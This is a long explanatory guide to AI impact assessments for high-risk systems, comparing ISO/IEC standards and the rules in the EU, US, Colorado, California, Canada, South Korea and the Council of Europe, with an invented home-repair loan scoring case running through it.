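# AI impact assessments for high-risk systems: stages, reassessment, risk treatment and documentation

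## What is an AI impact assessment?

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of an AI system's possible effects on individuals, groups and society, together with the measures an organisation will take to address them. The organisation does the assessment before it puts the system to use and repeats it when something relevant changes. The duty applies mostly to high-risk systems, which a law or policy subjects to stricter rules because they could affect people's rights or safety. Under EU law, for example, these include software that scores people for credit. The European Union, Canada, South Korea, the US federal government and some US states now require or encourage an assessment in some form.

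An AI impact assessment examines harm and benefit to people who may have no say in the organisation that runs the system, which sets it apart from other paperwork about AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which publish joint standards for information technology, have defined the term twice. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) defines it as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the impacts of AI on individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) keeps most of that wording but replaces the three verbs with "considered".

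The older definition is stronger, since an organisation can consider a harm without acting on it. It is also closer to EU law. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, legal scholar Mantelero (2024) argues that EU law requires organisations to use the results to prevent or mitigate risk. The change of verb probably matters less in practice than it seems to, because 42005 has a separate clause on measures to address harms and benefits.

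### The home-repair loan case

In an invented example, a regional housing agency lends money to homeowners for urgent repairs to roofs, wiring and boilers. It receives more applications than its staff can read closely, so it buys a model from a software vendor to score each applicant's likelihood of repaying. Applications above a cut-off score go straight to approval. Those below it go to a caseworker, who may approve a smaller loan, ask for more documents or refuse. The applicants never deal with the vendor or use the software.

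### How it differs from a risk assessment, an audit and a conformity assessment

An enterprise risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk published in 2023 and adopted as a European standard in 2024, builds on the general risk standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as a deviation from objectives, for better or worse. The housing agency's risk assessment would note that biased scores could lead to lawsuits and bad loans, while its impact assessment would note that a pensioner could spend the winter under a leaking roof. For privacy, standard 27557 (ISO/IEC, 2022) similarly separates impacts on individuals from consequences for the organisation, such as reputational damage.

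Harm to people often harms the organisation too, because injured people complain and sue. But some harm to people costs the organisation nothing. An agency that wrongly refuses an applicant, for example, loses no money if the applicant never learns why. Such cases are the main reason to assess harm to people in a separate study.

The standards separate the two assessments less clearly. Under 42001 an AI risk assessment must cover consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies", so both assessments cover people outside the organisation. *The difference between AI impact and risk assessments*, a Substack post, describes its writer's early difficulty in telling the two apart from these definitions. Mantelero writes that EU legislation on the digital society does not distinguish between the two concepts, and the article uses the terms interchangeably. Some safety standards also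 use "risk" only for bad outcomes, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that this difference in usage often causes confusion. The remaining difference is that the organisation's own losses count in the risk assessment but not in the impact assessment.

An audit is easier to distinguish from an impact assessment. ISO/IEC define an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. An organisation's own staff may carry it out, but the criteria are set beforehand. For example, an auditor could check whether the agency's caseworkers recorded a reason for every refusal, as agency policy requires. Impact assessors have a more open-ended task, which includes finding effects that no existing criterion covers.

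In a conformity assessment, the supplier of a high-risk system shows that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The vendor would use it to show, for instance, that the scoring model keeps proper logs and is accurate enough. This partly overlaps with an impact assessment, because the supplier must also examine risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing adequate technical information.

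Mantelero objects that this treats the product in isolation. In one of the article's examples, the AI system in a health-screening programme works correctly but takes its inputs from poor diagnostic instruments. This leads to more false positives and false negatives, and inspecting the AI system's design would not reveal the problem. The same decision-support tool can also pose different risks in a humanitarian emergency than in ordinary conditions, because people under stress use it less well and the data are worse.

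### What providers and deployers each know

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the loan case, this is the vendor. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the housing agency. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, which Article 26 relies on, covers any person, public authority, agency or other body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Affected people are those the system helps make decisions about, or who are otherwise affected by it, whether or not they use it. In the loan case, they include the applicants and the families who live with them.

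Terms for these roles vary between texts, which can confuse readers. In ISO/IEC 42001's list of roles, the housing agency would most naturally be an "AI customer" and the applicants "AI subjects", while "AI deployers" are a kind of AI producer. "User" is the least helpful term because the caseworker uses the model but the result affects the applicant.

The split between provider and deployer matters because neither can do the assessment well alone. The vendor knows what data went into the model, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail, but the agency can see little of this from outside. Recital 72 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as the reason for requiring transparency before a high-risk system reaches the market. The agency knows who applies, in what circumstances, and what a refusal means to them. Recital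 93 states that deployers understand the context and the people likely to be affected, including vulnerable groups, more precisely than developers do, and so can spot significant risks that the developers did not foresee.

Suppose the vendor trained its model on the records of people who had obtained bank loans, and the agency's typical applicant is someone the banks turned away. Together, these facts suggest that the scores may be least reliable for the people the agency exists to serve. Neither fact is alarming alone, so only someone who knows both would notice the risk.

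The information needed for an impact assessment can be hard to gather in one place. ISO/IEC warn that intellectual property, contracts and market restrictions can limit a developer's ability to track how customers use a system. Mantelero argues that a deployer cannot properly assess effects on fundamental rights without information from the provider, and that the AI Act does not organise this exchange well. Several provisions point towards disclosure, but their wording is rather vague, and a clear duty on the provider to share its own findings would have worked better. The criticism seems fair, and the problem is worst for small public bodies, which have little bargaining power over a vendor.

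Affected people know things that neither organisation does. ISO/IEC advise that these people can help define what counts as fair and identify bias in how a system works, and that a system may affect more people than an organisation first foresaw.

### Where the instrument came from

Impact assessment was in use decades before it was applied to AI. Clarke, an Australian consultant who has written at length on privacy, uses the term for processes that aim to identify the future consequences of a current or proposed action. The best-known model is environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to write up the result in an environmental impact statement. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) concede in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*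 that these statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but report that agencies became more sensitive to environmental values and the public became better informed.

Privacy impact assessments came next and, according to Mantelero, have been in use since the mid-1990s. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a similar assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), for high-risk processing of personal data. Human rights impact assessments developed separately. Companies have carried them out on projects such as mines, mostly in response to situations that had already become critical, and were free to decide which of the suggested remedies to adopt.

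The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, applied these traditions to algorithms in 2018. It first recommended the idea to a New York City task force in a short text, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), and then published the full proposal by Reisman and colleagues in April. The proposal covered public agencies. Before acquiring an automated decision system, an agency would publish its definition of such systems and disclose the purpose, reach and timetable of the system it planned to acquire. It would then assess possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public could comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct.

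Reisman and colleagues chose this timing because, before a contract exists, an agency can still negotiate or walk away, and elected officials can still object. They also saw that a rule tied to purchasing could miss systems that agencies got for free. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted the assessment to cover every system before deployment, however the agency acquired it.

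They contrasted their design with the DPIA, which covers both private and public organisations but is not shared with the public and has no built-in review by outside researchers. Governments took up the idea in a more limited form. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making requires federal agencies to complete what *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes as a checklist-style version. In the same year, members of the US Congress proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have extended impact assessments to companies with large numbers of users.

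The EU AI Act of 2024 added the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 requires of certain deployers before first use. The European Parliament secured its inclusion during the negotiations, despite the objection that the DPIA already served this purpose. Mantelero answers that in practice DPIAs give minimal attention to rights other than data protection, and that analysing an issue such as discrimination in the categories of data protection law obscures why the assessor reached a conclusion. This is a good criticism of how organisations fill in DPIAs, but a weaker one of Article 35 of the GDPR itself, which refers to people's rights and freedoms in general. A conscientious DPIA on the loan model could cover much of the same ground as a FRIA.

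On 28 May 2025 ISO/IEC published 42005, voluntary guidance on impact assessment for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It differs greatly in aim from the 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who wanted outsiders to scrutinise agencies and have a right to object. The ISO/IEC version is a management procedure that each organisation shapes for itself. In the final draft of *AI system impact assessment* (2025), ISO/IEC advised making documentation of the process available to interested parties "where appropriate".

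### How three ISO/IEC standards divide the work

| Standard | Published | Type | Subject | Use by the housing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Requirements | The management system: policy, responsibilities, processes, review | Decide who runs assessments and who signs them off |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance | Managing AI risk in light of the organisation's objectives | Weigh loan losses, complaints and legal exposure |
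| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Guidance | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | Study what happens to applicants with low scores |

Only 42001 contains requirements, and they bind only organisations that choose to adopt it or accept it in a contract. These organisations must have an impact assessment process that covers a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes. Foreseeable misuse is use that the provider did not intend but that results from readily predictable behaviour, such as when a caseworker stops reading the files and refuses everyone below the cut-off. Organisations can use 42005 for the method, and its annexes cover using it with the other two standards.

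The organisation must then take the results into account in its risk assessment. After that, it selects controls and draws up a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. Another standard, 38507, covers the governing body above those managers.

ISO/IEC also associate 42001 with "conformity assessment", but in a different sense from the EU AI Act. Conformity with 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI, while the Act's procedure concerns a particular system. The housing agency could have an excellent management system and still have bought a poor model.

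### The cycle

The agency's staff first assess how the score may affect applicants, before it is used in any live decision. Next comes risk treatment, which means choosing and carrying out measures that avoid, reduce, share or knowingly accept a risk. The risk that remains afterwards is called the residual risk. Staff document their findings and decisions in different forms for caseworkers, applicants, regulators and the public. They monitor the model once it is running, because the first assessment is partly a forecast. Eventually a reassessment trigger will require them to review the assessment or do it again. A trigger is a date, change or event, such as a new version of the model or a new group of applicants.

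## Who has to assess which systems, and from when?

Whether the housing agency must carry out an impact assessment depends mostly on where it is. In an EU country, it needs a DPIA before it scores its first applicant and will later also need a FRIA. South Korean law instead applies to the vendor, which only has to make an effort to carry out an assessment. Colorado passed an assessment requirement but repealed it two years later, before any company had to comply.

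| Regime | Who must assess | Which systems | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies and private providers of public services; for credit scoring and life and health insurance, any deployer | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Binding law | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| EU: DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | High-risk processing, with or without AI | Binding law | In force since May 2018 |
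| US federal government: M-25-21 | Executive-branch agencies | "High-impact" AI | Binding on agencies; gives the public no rights | Deadline passed on 3 April 2026 |
| Colorado | Nobody | None | Repealed in May 2026 | A law on notices and human review starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California: privacy regulations | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds | Automated technology for significant decisions, among other uses | Binding regulation | In force since 1 January 2026; older uses have until 31 December 2027 |
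| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Binding government policy, not a statute | In force |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Companies that develop AI or build it into their products and services | "High-impact" AI | Duty to make an effort | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, through their own law | AI used by public authorities or on their behalf; more freedom for other private uses | Treaty | Open for signature since September 2024 |

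### Which EU deployers need a FRIA

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only for systems covered by Annex III. A public hospital therefore needs no FRIA for diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device.

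Which listed systems a deployer must assess depends on who the deployer is. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess every listed system except safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. Other deployers need a FRIA only for systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Software that only detects financial fraud does not count as credit scoring. The amended wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

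Under this rule, a supermarket chain that filters job applications with AI needs no FRIA, even though the system is high-risk, while a city council using the same software does need one. The Act does not define "public services", but Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A housing association that lets social housing is therefore probably covered, while a commercial landlord probably is not.

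Article 27 applies to the loan agency both as a public body using a listed system and as a deployer of credit scoring. If a private bank took over the programme, the duty would still apply, because the bank would also be scoring credit.

A provider can still argue that a listed system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement, documents it and registers the system. If the judgement is right, the deployer does not have to carry out a FRIA either, although it may know more than the provider about the people at risk. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, wants the exemption applied clearly and narrowly, and providers' use of it closely monitored.

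The vendor of the loan model could not use the exemption because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Predicting from personal data whether someone will repay a loan is profiling.

### When the EU duty starts

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 27. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which moved the start date to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

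The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards. A FRIA depends on them much less than a conformity assessment does. But a deployer must draw on the information that the provider supplies under Article 13, and the provider's duty to supply it was postponed to the same date. If the FRIA duty had started earlier, agencies would have been asking vendors for documents that the vendors were not yet required to write.

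Police forces need a FRIA sooner if they use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, allows this use only under narrow conditions, including a completed FRIA.

Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Orrick describes such a system as "substantially modified". But the Act defines "substantial modification" separately, and Article 111(2) does not use the term, so the two tests may not match.

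For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers of those that are high-risk must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. If the housing agency starts scoring applicants in March 2027, it could run the model for more than three years without a FRIA. A private lender using an older model would have no deadline as long as the design stayed much the same. The exemption also seems to depend on when the system reached the market, which would let a bank adopt an older product in 2029 without a FRIA. Vendors and buyers therefore have a reason to get systems on the market before December 2027.

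The official form is not ready. Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, to develop a questionnaire template. The Office prepared a draft with input from FRA, and the Commission is taking comments on it from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it.

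Article 27 is binding, but the penalties for breaching it are less certain than for related duties. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for a list of breaches that includes deployers' obligations under Article 26 but not those under Article 27. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures, and each state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The loan agency might therefore face a fine for skipping its FRIA in one country and only a warning in another.

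### How a FRIA relates to a DPIA

The GDPR's DPIA duty already applies, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable, so the agency must complete a DPIA before it launches the model. One of the GDPR's examples of high-risk processing is the systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The loan score fits that description, even though a caseworker makes the final decision on low-scoring applications.

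The DPIA and FRIA duties overlap only partly. A private employer that profiles job applicants will usually need a DPIA but no FRIA. Most organisations that need a FRIA will already have a DPIA to work from, because a listed system that affects individuals nearly always processes their personal data.

Before the Omnibus, Article 27(4) provided that where a DPIA already met some of the obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. That left deployers unsure how much they had to repeat. The amended text lets them refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA, and the official template must allow both.

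The amendment reduces repetition, but the agency still needs a FRIA with every element that Article 27 lists. Its DPIA would probably already describe the scoring process and the applicants, so the FRIA could refer to those pages. The agency might need to add text on how caseworkers are to supervise the score under the vendor's instructions, and on where applicants can complain.

Some organisations had already combined the DPIA and the FRIA. DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, begins with one description of the project, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has separate checks for whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. This order seems sensible because both assessments need the same facts. But an agency that fills its FRIA with cross-references to its DPIA could repeat the neglect of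 rights beyond data protection that Mantelero finds in DPIAs.

### US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI. The requirement is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21, which replaced an earlier one, M-24-10. It covers executive departments and independent regulatory agencies, but not state and local governments or AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the assessment requirement.

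AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers access to housing, credit, education, insurance and employment, among other things. Vought added fifteen categories in which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for their decisions or actions. These include the movements of robots that could injure people, crime forecasts, and decisions on federal benefits, "to include loans and access to public housing".

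To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can later overrule the official. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

Suppose a federal department ran the repair-loan programme. The score alone approves everyone above the cut-off, so it is a principal basis for those decisions. Rebuttal would be plausible only if the department had caseworkers read every file and treat the score as one minor item among many. That change would not help in the EU, where the profiling rule would keep the system high-risk.

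The department would have two other ways to avoid or postpone an assessment:

- It could run a pilot. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, and the department must still apply the memorandum's safeguards where practicable. Scoring two hundred volunteers for three months would probably qualify.
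- It could obtain a waiver. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must confirm the waiver every year.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these rules for high-impact AI. They must stop using any such system that does not comply. On paper, this consequence is stricter than any attached to Article 27, but the executive branch enforces it internally. Vought noted that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a rejected applicant could not sue just because an agency had skipped the assessment.

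### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed a general AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and it required both developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, but on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law.

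The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including loan decisions. A lender using the model would have to tell applicants about it and explain any refusal. The lender would also have to let applicants correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer them a human review. It would not have to study the model's effects on applicants beforehand.

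The case for repeal was mainly about cost and complexity. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when signing the original law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the abandoned duties as burdensome and reports extensive pushback from industry. Supporters of a narrower law could also point to liability after the fact. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that draft language from Polis made developers liable for discriminatory results when customers used a tool as designed, and customers liable when they did not. The final law divides liability by relative fault.

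Civil-society groups thought the new law weakened protections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, lists impact assessments among the "many important safety and testing requirements" that the legislature removed (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). EPIC also objects that the law exempts many likely users of automated decisions and does not let individuals sue under it.

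Neither Davis Wright Tremaine nor EPIC gives figures for what the assessments would have cost or prevented, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. But notices to individuals are a poor substitute for an assessment when it comes to finding patterns across decisions. If the model underrated everyone from one district, each refused applicant would get a reasonable-looking explanation of their own refusal, and none could see the pattern. Human review might correct some of the refusals without anyone asking why there were so many.

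The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026, before the repeal. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause. It also brought a free-speech claim. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April and argued that the law "compels discrimination", presumably because a company might have to treat groups differently to even out results. EPIC describes the suit as aimed particularly at the rules on algorithmic discrimination. If that is right, the legislature removed more than the suit required, since it could have dropped those rules and kept an assessment.

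On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested. The state attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before, or within 14 days after, a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The pause also covers replacement legislation from the same session, so it protects companies under SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had until 11 June to file. A case summary dated 1 June, *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026), listed the suit as ongoing. EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the claims moot.

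In July, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), although the state had already repealed it.

### California's privacy regulations

California kept a duty to assess and placed it in privacy law. California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, require a business to complete a risk assessment before it starts processing personal information in ways that present a significant risk to privacy. These include using automated technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that were already doing such processing before 2026 have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment.

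The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's "materially influence". In the loan case, the automatic approvals would meet this test, but the refusals might not, because a caseworker with real authority decides them. The lender would still have to do the assessment because of the approvals, even though the people most at risk are those the model scores low.

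The regulations do not bind the housing agency, since the state's privacy act covers for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds. They also apply to fewer lenders than the list of decisions suggests, because the act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That information includes much of what banks hold on their borrowers.

### Canada, South Korea and the Council of Europe

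Canada's directive is government policy rather than an act of Parliament. It binds federal departments but not provinces, cities or private companies. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, before it puts an automated decision system into production. The directive applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, except national security systems.

The Canadian rules are broader than the US federal rule in one respect, because they cover systems that assist a human decision-maker's judgement, even if they are far from the principal basis for the decision. A federal department that gave caseworkers the loan score as one item among many would still have to assess it. A regional housing agency would not be covered unless its province had similar rules.

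South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and classes loan screening as a high-impact use. Under Article 35, companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it "shall endeavour" to assess how a high-impact product or service would affect people's fundamental rights before they offer it. A company that makes no serious attempt is arguably in breach, but the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 35.

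Public purchasing may create stronger pressure to assess, because Article 35 also directs state bodies to give priority to high-impact products that have undergone an assessment. A Korean housing agency would not have to assess the loan model itself, but it would have a reason to choose a vendor that had. The vendor's assessment would be better suited to effects of the model's design than to effects that depend on the agency's own cut-off and caseworkers.

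The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16 requires states that join to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other appropriate means. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. The housing agency would have no obligations under the convention itself, only under any national or EU law that puts it into effect.

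## What are the stages of an assessment, and who takes part?

Laws on AI impact assessment mostly list what the finished document must contain and leave the order of work to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), outlines the work more fully. Clause 5 covers the process, including timing (5.4), scope (5.5), responsibilities (5.6), thresholds for sensitive uses (5.7), approval (5.11) and monitoring (5.12). Clause 6 covers the written assessment: its scope (6.2), the system (6.3), data (6.4), algorithms and models (6.5), the environment in which the system will run (6.6), interested parties (6.7), impacts (6.8) and measures (6.9). An organisation can probably settle most of clause 5 once for all its systems, but it has to work through clause 6 for each one.

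Together the two clauses suggest about ten stages, which the housing agency could divide among its staff like this:

| Stage | Input | Output | Responsible person | Part of 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Proposed use, legal definitions | Written decision on whether to assess | Compliance officer | 5.7 |
| Scoping | Purchase plan, programme rules | Boundaries, timetable, named team | Head of the loan programme | 5.5, 5.6, 6.2 |
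| Describing the system and data | Vendor's documents, test results, interviews | Factual account of how the score works and how staff will use it | Data analyst, with the vendor | 6.3 to 6.6 |
| Mapping affected people | Application records, caseworkers' experience | List of affected groups | Senior caseworker | 6.7 |
| Identifying impacts | System description, list of groups | Possible harms and benefits for each group | Head of the loan programme, with the whole team | 5.8, 6.8 |
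| Analysing impacts | List of impacts, evidence about each | Ranked impacts | Data analyst, with the whole team | 5.9, 6.8 |
| Choosing measures | Ranked impacts, budget | Plan with a person and a deadline for each measure | Head of the loan programme | 6.9 |
| Independent review | Draft assessment and its evidence | Written comments and the team's reply | Reviewer from outside the project | No clause of that name |
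| Approval | Assessment, plan, reviewer's comments | Signed decision to launch, change or drop the system | Agency director | 5.11 |
| Monitoring | Live scores, refusals, complaints | Corrections or a new assessment | Head of quality control | 5.12 |

### From screening to monitoring

Screening determines whether a system needs a full assessment. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the standard encourages organisations to use a triage tool for this and to document what they count as high-risk. They should base their thresholds on the law, ethical frameworks, the expectations of interested parties and the state of the art, and have a set procedure for escalating sensitive uses. It matters who does the screening, because a project team eager to launch has a reason to find that no assessment is necessary. In the EU, the law already determines whether the loan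 model needs a full assessment.

The scope should cover the agency's own procedures as well as the vendor's software. A team that looked only at the model would check how well the score predicts repayment but overlook the cut-off, which the agency sets, and what caseworkers do with the files that fall below it.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT released *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026) ("AI impact assessment guideline") on the day the AI Basic Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. To describe the system, the guideline advises assessors to read the technical documents, interview developers and operators, and record how the system works at each step: collecting data, analysing it, making a decision and gathering feedback. It also advises them to leave out value judgements at this stage. The later list of harms is then based more on how this system operates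 than on general worries about AI.

In the loan case, the feedback step reveals a problem because the vendor retrains its model on whether borrowers repaid. Refused applicants never had a loan to repay, so the vendor can't tell from this data whether the score was wrong about them.

If a vendor refuses to share its code or data, US federal agencies must test the system from outside under Vought's rules on testing before deployment. They can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

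The Korean ministry sorts affected people into three groups, following a UNESCO scheme. The first group feels the system's effects directly. The second feels them indirectly, through their relationship to the first group or a change in their surroundings. The third is affected in ways nobody expected, and assessors identify it by imagining extreme or unlikely events. In one of the ministry's invented examples, a hospital system trained on biased records uses homelessness to judge how urgently a patient needs care. Patients suffer directly, and their families and doctors indirectly. The unexpected group includes public health officials, who may later base policy on the distorted data. For the loan model, the three groups would include applicants, neighbours who share a leaking roof, and homeowners who hear about the score and never apply.

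To identify impacts, assessors write scenarios that link a mechanism in the system to a danger and then to a right. The ministry wants them to start with a wide range of scenarios, including unlikely ones, and consider how realistic they are afterwards. Each scenario should be tied to the particular use, because the same technique can pose different dangers in different settings. Pattern recognition in an intensive care unit may miss a dying patient, while in a chatbot for patients the main danger is a leak of private data. One example in the ministry's list of threatened rights, a credit-scoring system that rates loan applicants differently because of where they live, closely fits the housing agency.

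The ministry advises assessors to leave human dignity and the pursuit of happiness off the list, because in Korean constitutional law these only supplement more specific rights. Omitting them makes the form tidier but leaves no obvious place to record some harms. For example, an applicant who has to plead with three officials against an unexplained number may feel humiliated but be unable to name a more specific right.

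The team then rates the impacts and chooses measures. Someone with the power to stop the project should give approval. CMS notes that the procedure should state who signs and when the organisation needs outside validation. The stages need not run strictly in order. For example, if the reviewer finds a mistake in the description of the system, the team has to return to that stage and correct the description and everything that depends on it.

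### What the EU, the US and Canada require in writing

The three best-developed regimes require quite different documents. The EU AI Act requires six elements, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces in full as points (a) to (f). The US memorandum M-25-21 requires seven items, A to G. Canada's questionnaire has thirteen sections, with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the table, "separate rule" means that the regime covers the topic outside the required contents of the assessment.

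| Topic | EU: Article 27 | US: M-25-21 | Canada: questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff will use the system | (a) | A, in part | Sections 7 and 8 |
| Benefits, and comparison with existing methods | No | A and C | Section 2 |
| Data and model | Indirectly, in (d) | B | Sections 6, 9 and 11 |
| Period and frequency of use | (b) | No | Share of clients only, in section 8 |
| Affected groups | (c) | Only as information in the data, in B | Sections 3 and 8 |
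| Possible harms | (d) | C | Section 8 |
| Human oversight | (e) | Separate rule | Sections 8 and 12 |
| Measures against harm | (f), for when harm occurs | C | Sections 10 to 13 |
| Complaints and appeals | (f) | Separate rule | Section 12 |
| Reassessment | Separate rule | D | Separate rule |
| Costs and savings | No | E | In part, in section 2 |
| Consultation | No | Separate rule | Section 10 |
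| Independent review | No | F | Separate rule |
| Signature accepting the risk | No | G | No |

Article 27 omits the most. A deployer can complete all six elements without stating what good the system will do or whether another method would work as well. Some of these gaps exist because other assessments cover the missing topics. The provider deals with data quality in its conformity assessment, and the GDPR already requires the agency to consider in its DPIA whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

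Point (f) is harder to defend because it covers the measures a deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. Read literally, it would let the housing agency list the harms, open a complaints desk and do little to prevent those harms, since human oversight under point (e) is the only clearly preventive measure among the six. Recital 96 does describe oversight and complaint procedures as possible ways to mitigate risk. That supports Mantelero's view that EU law expects organisations to act on the results, but a reluctant deployer could still rely on the literal reading.

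The US list is strongest on the decision to use AI at all. Item A compares the expected benefit with existing agency processes, and item C covers the effects of both using and not using AI. The list is weakest on people, because no item requires a list of affected groups. Item C deals with effects on the privacy, civil rights and civil liberties of "the public", so an assessor could discuss the public at length and still miss pensioners who have no credit history. Vought does require human oversight, appeals and a channel for public feedback, but as separate practices, so someone who read only the assessment might not learn how they work.

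Canada's list is by far the longest. The wording appears in Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and several questions would suit the loan model well:

- Could any of the variables act as a proxy for a protected characteristic? A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity.
- Are there groups to whom the department should not apply the system?
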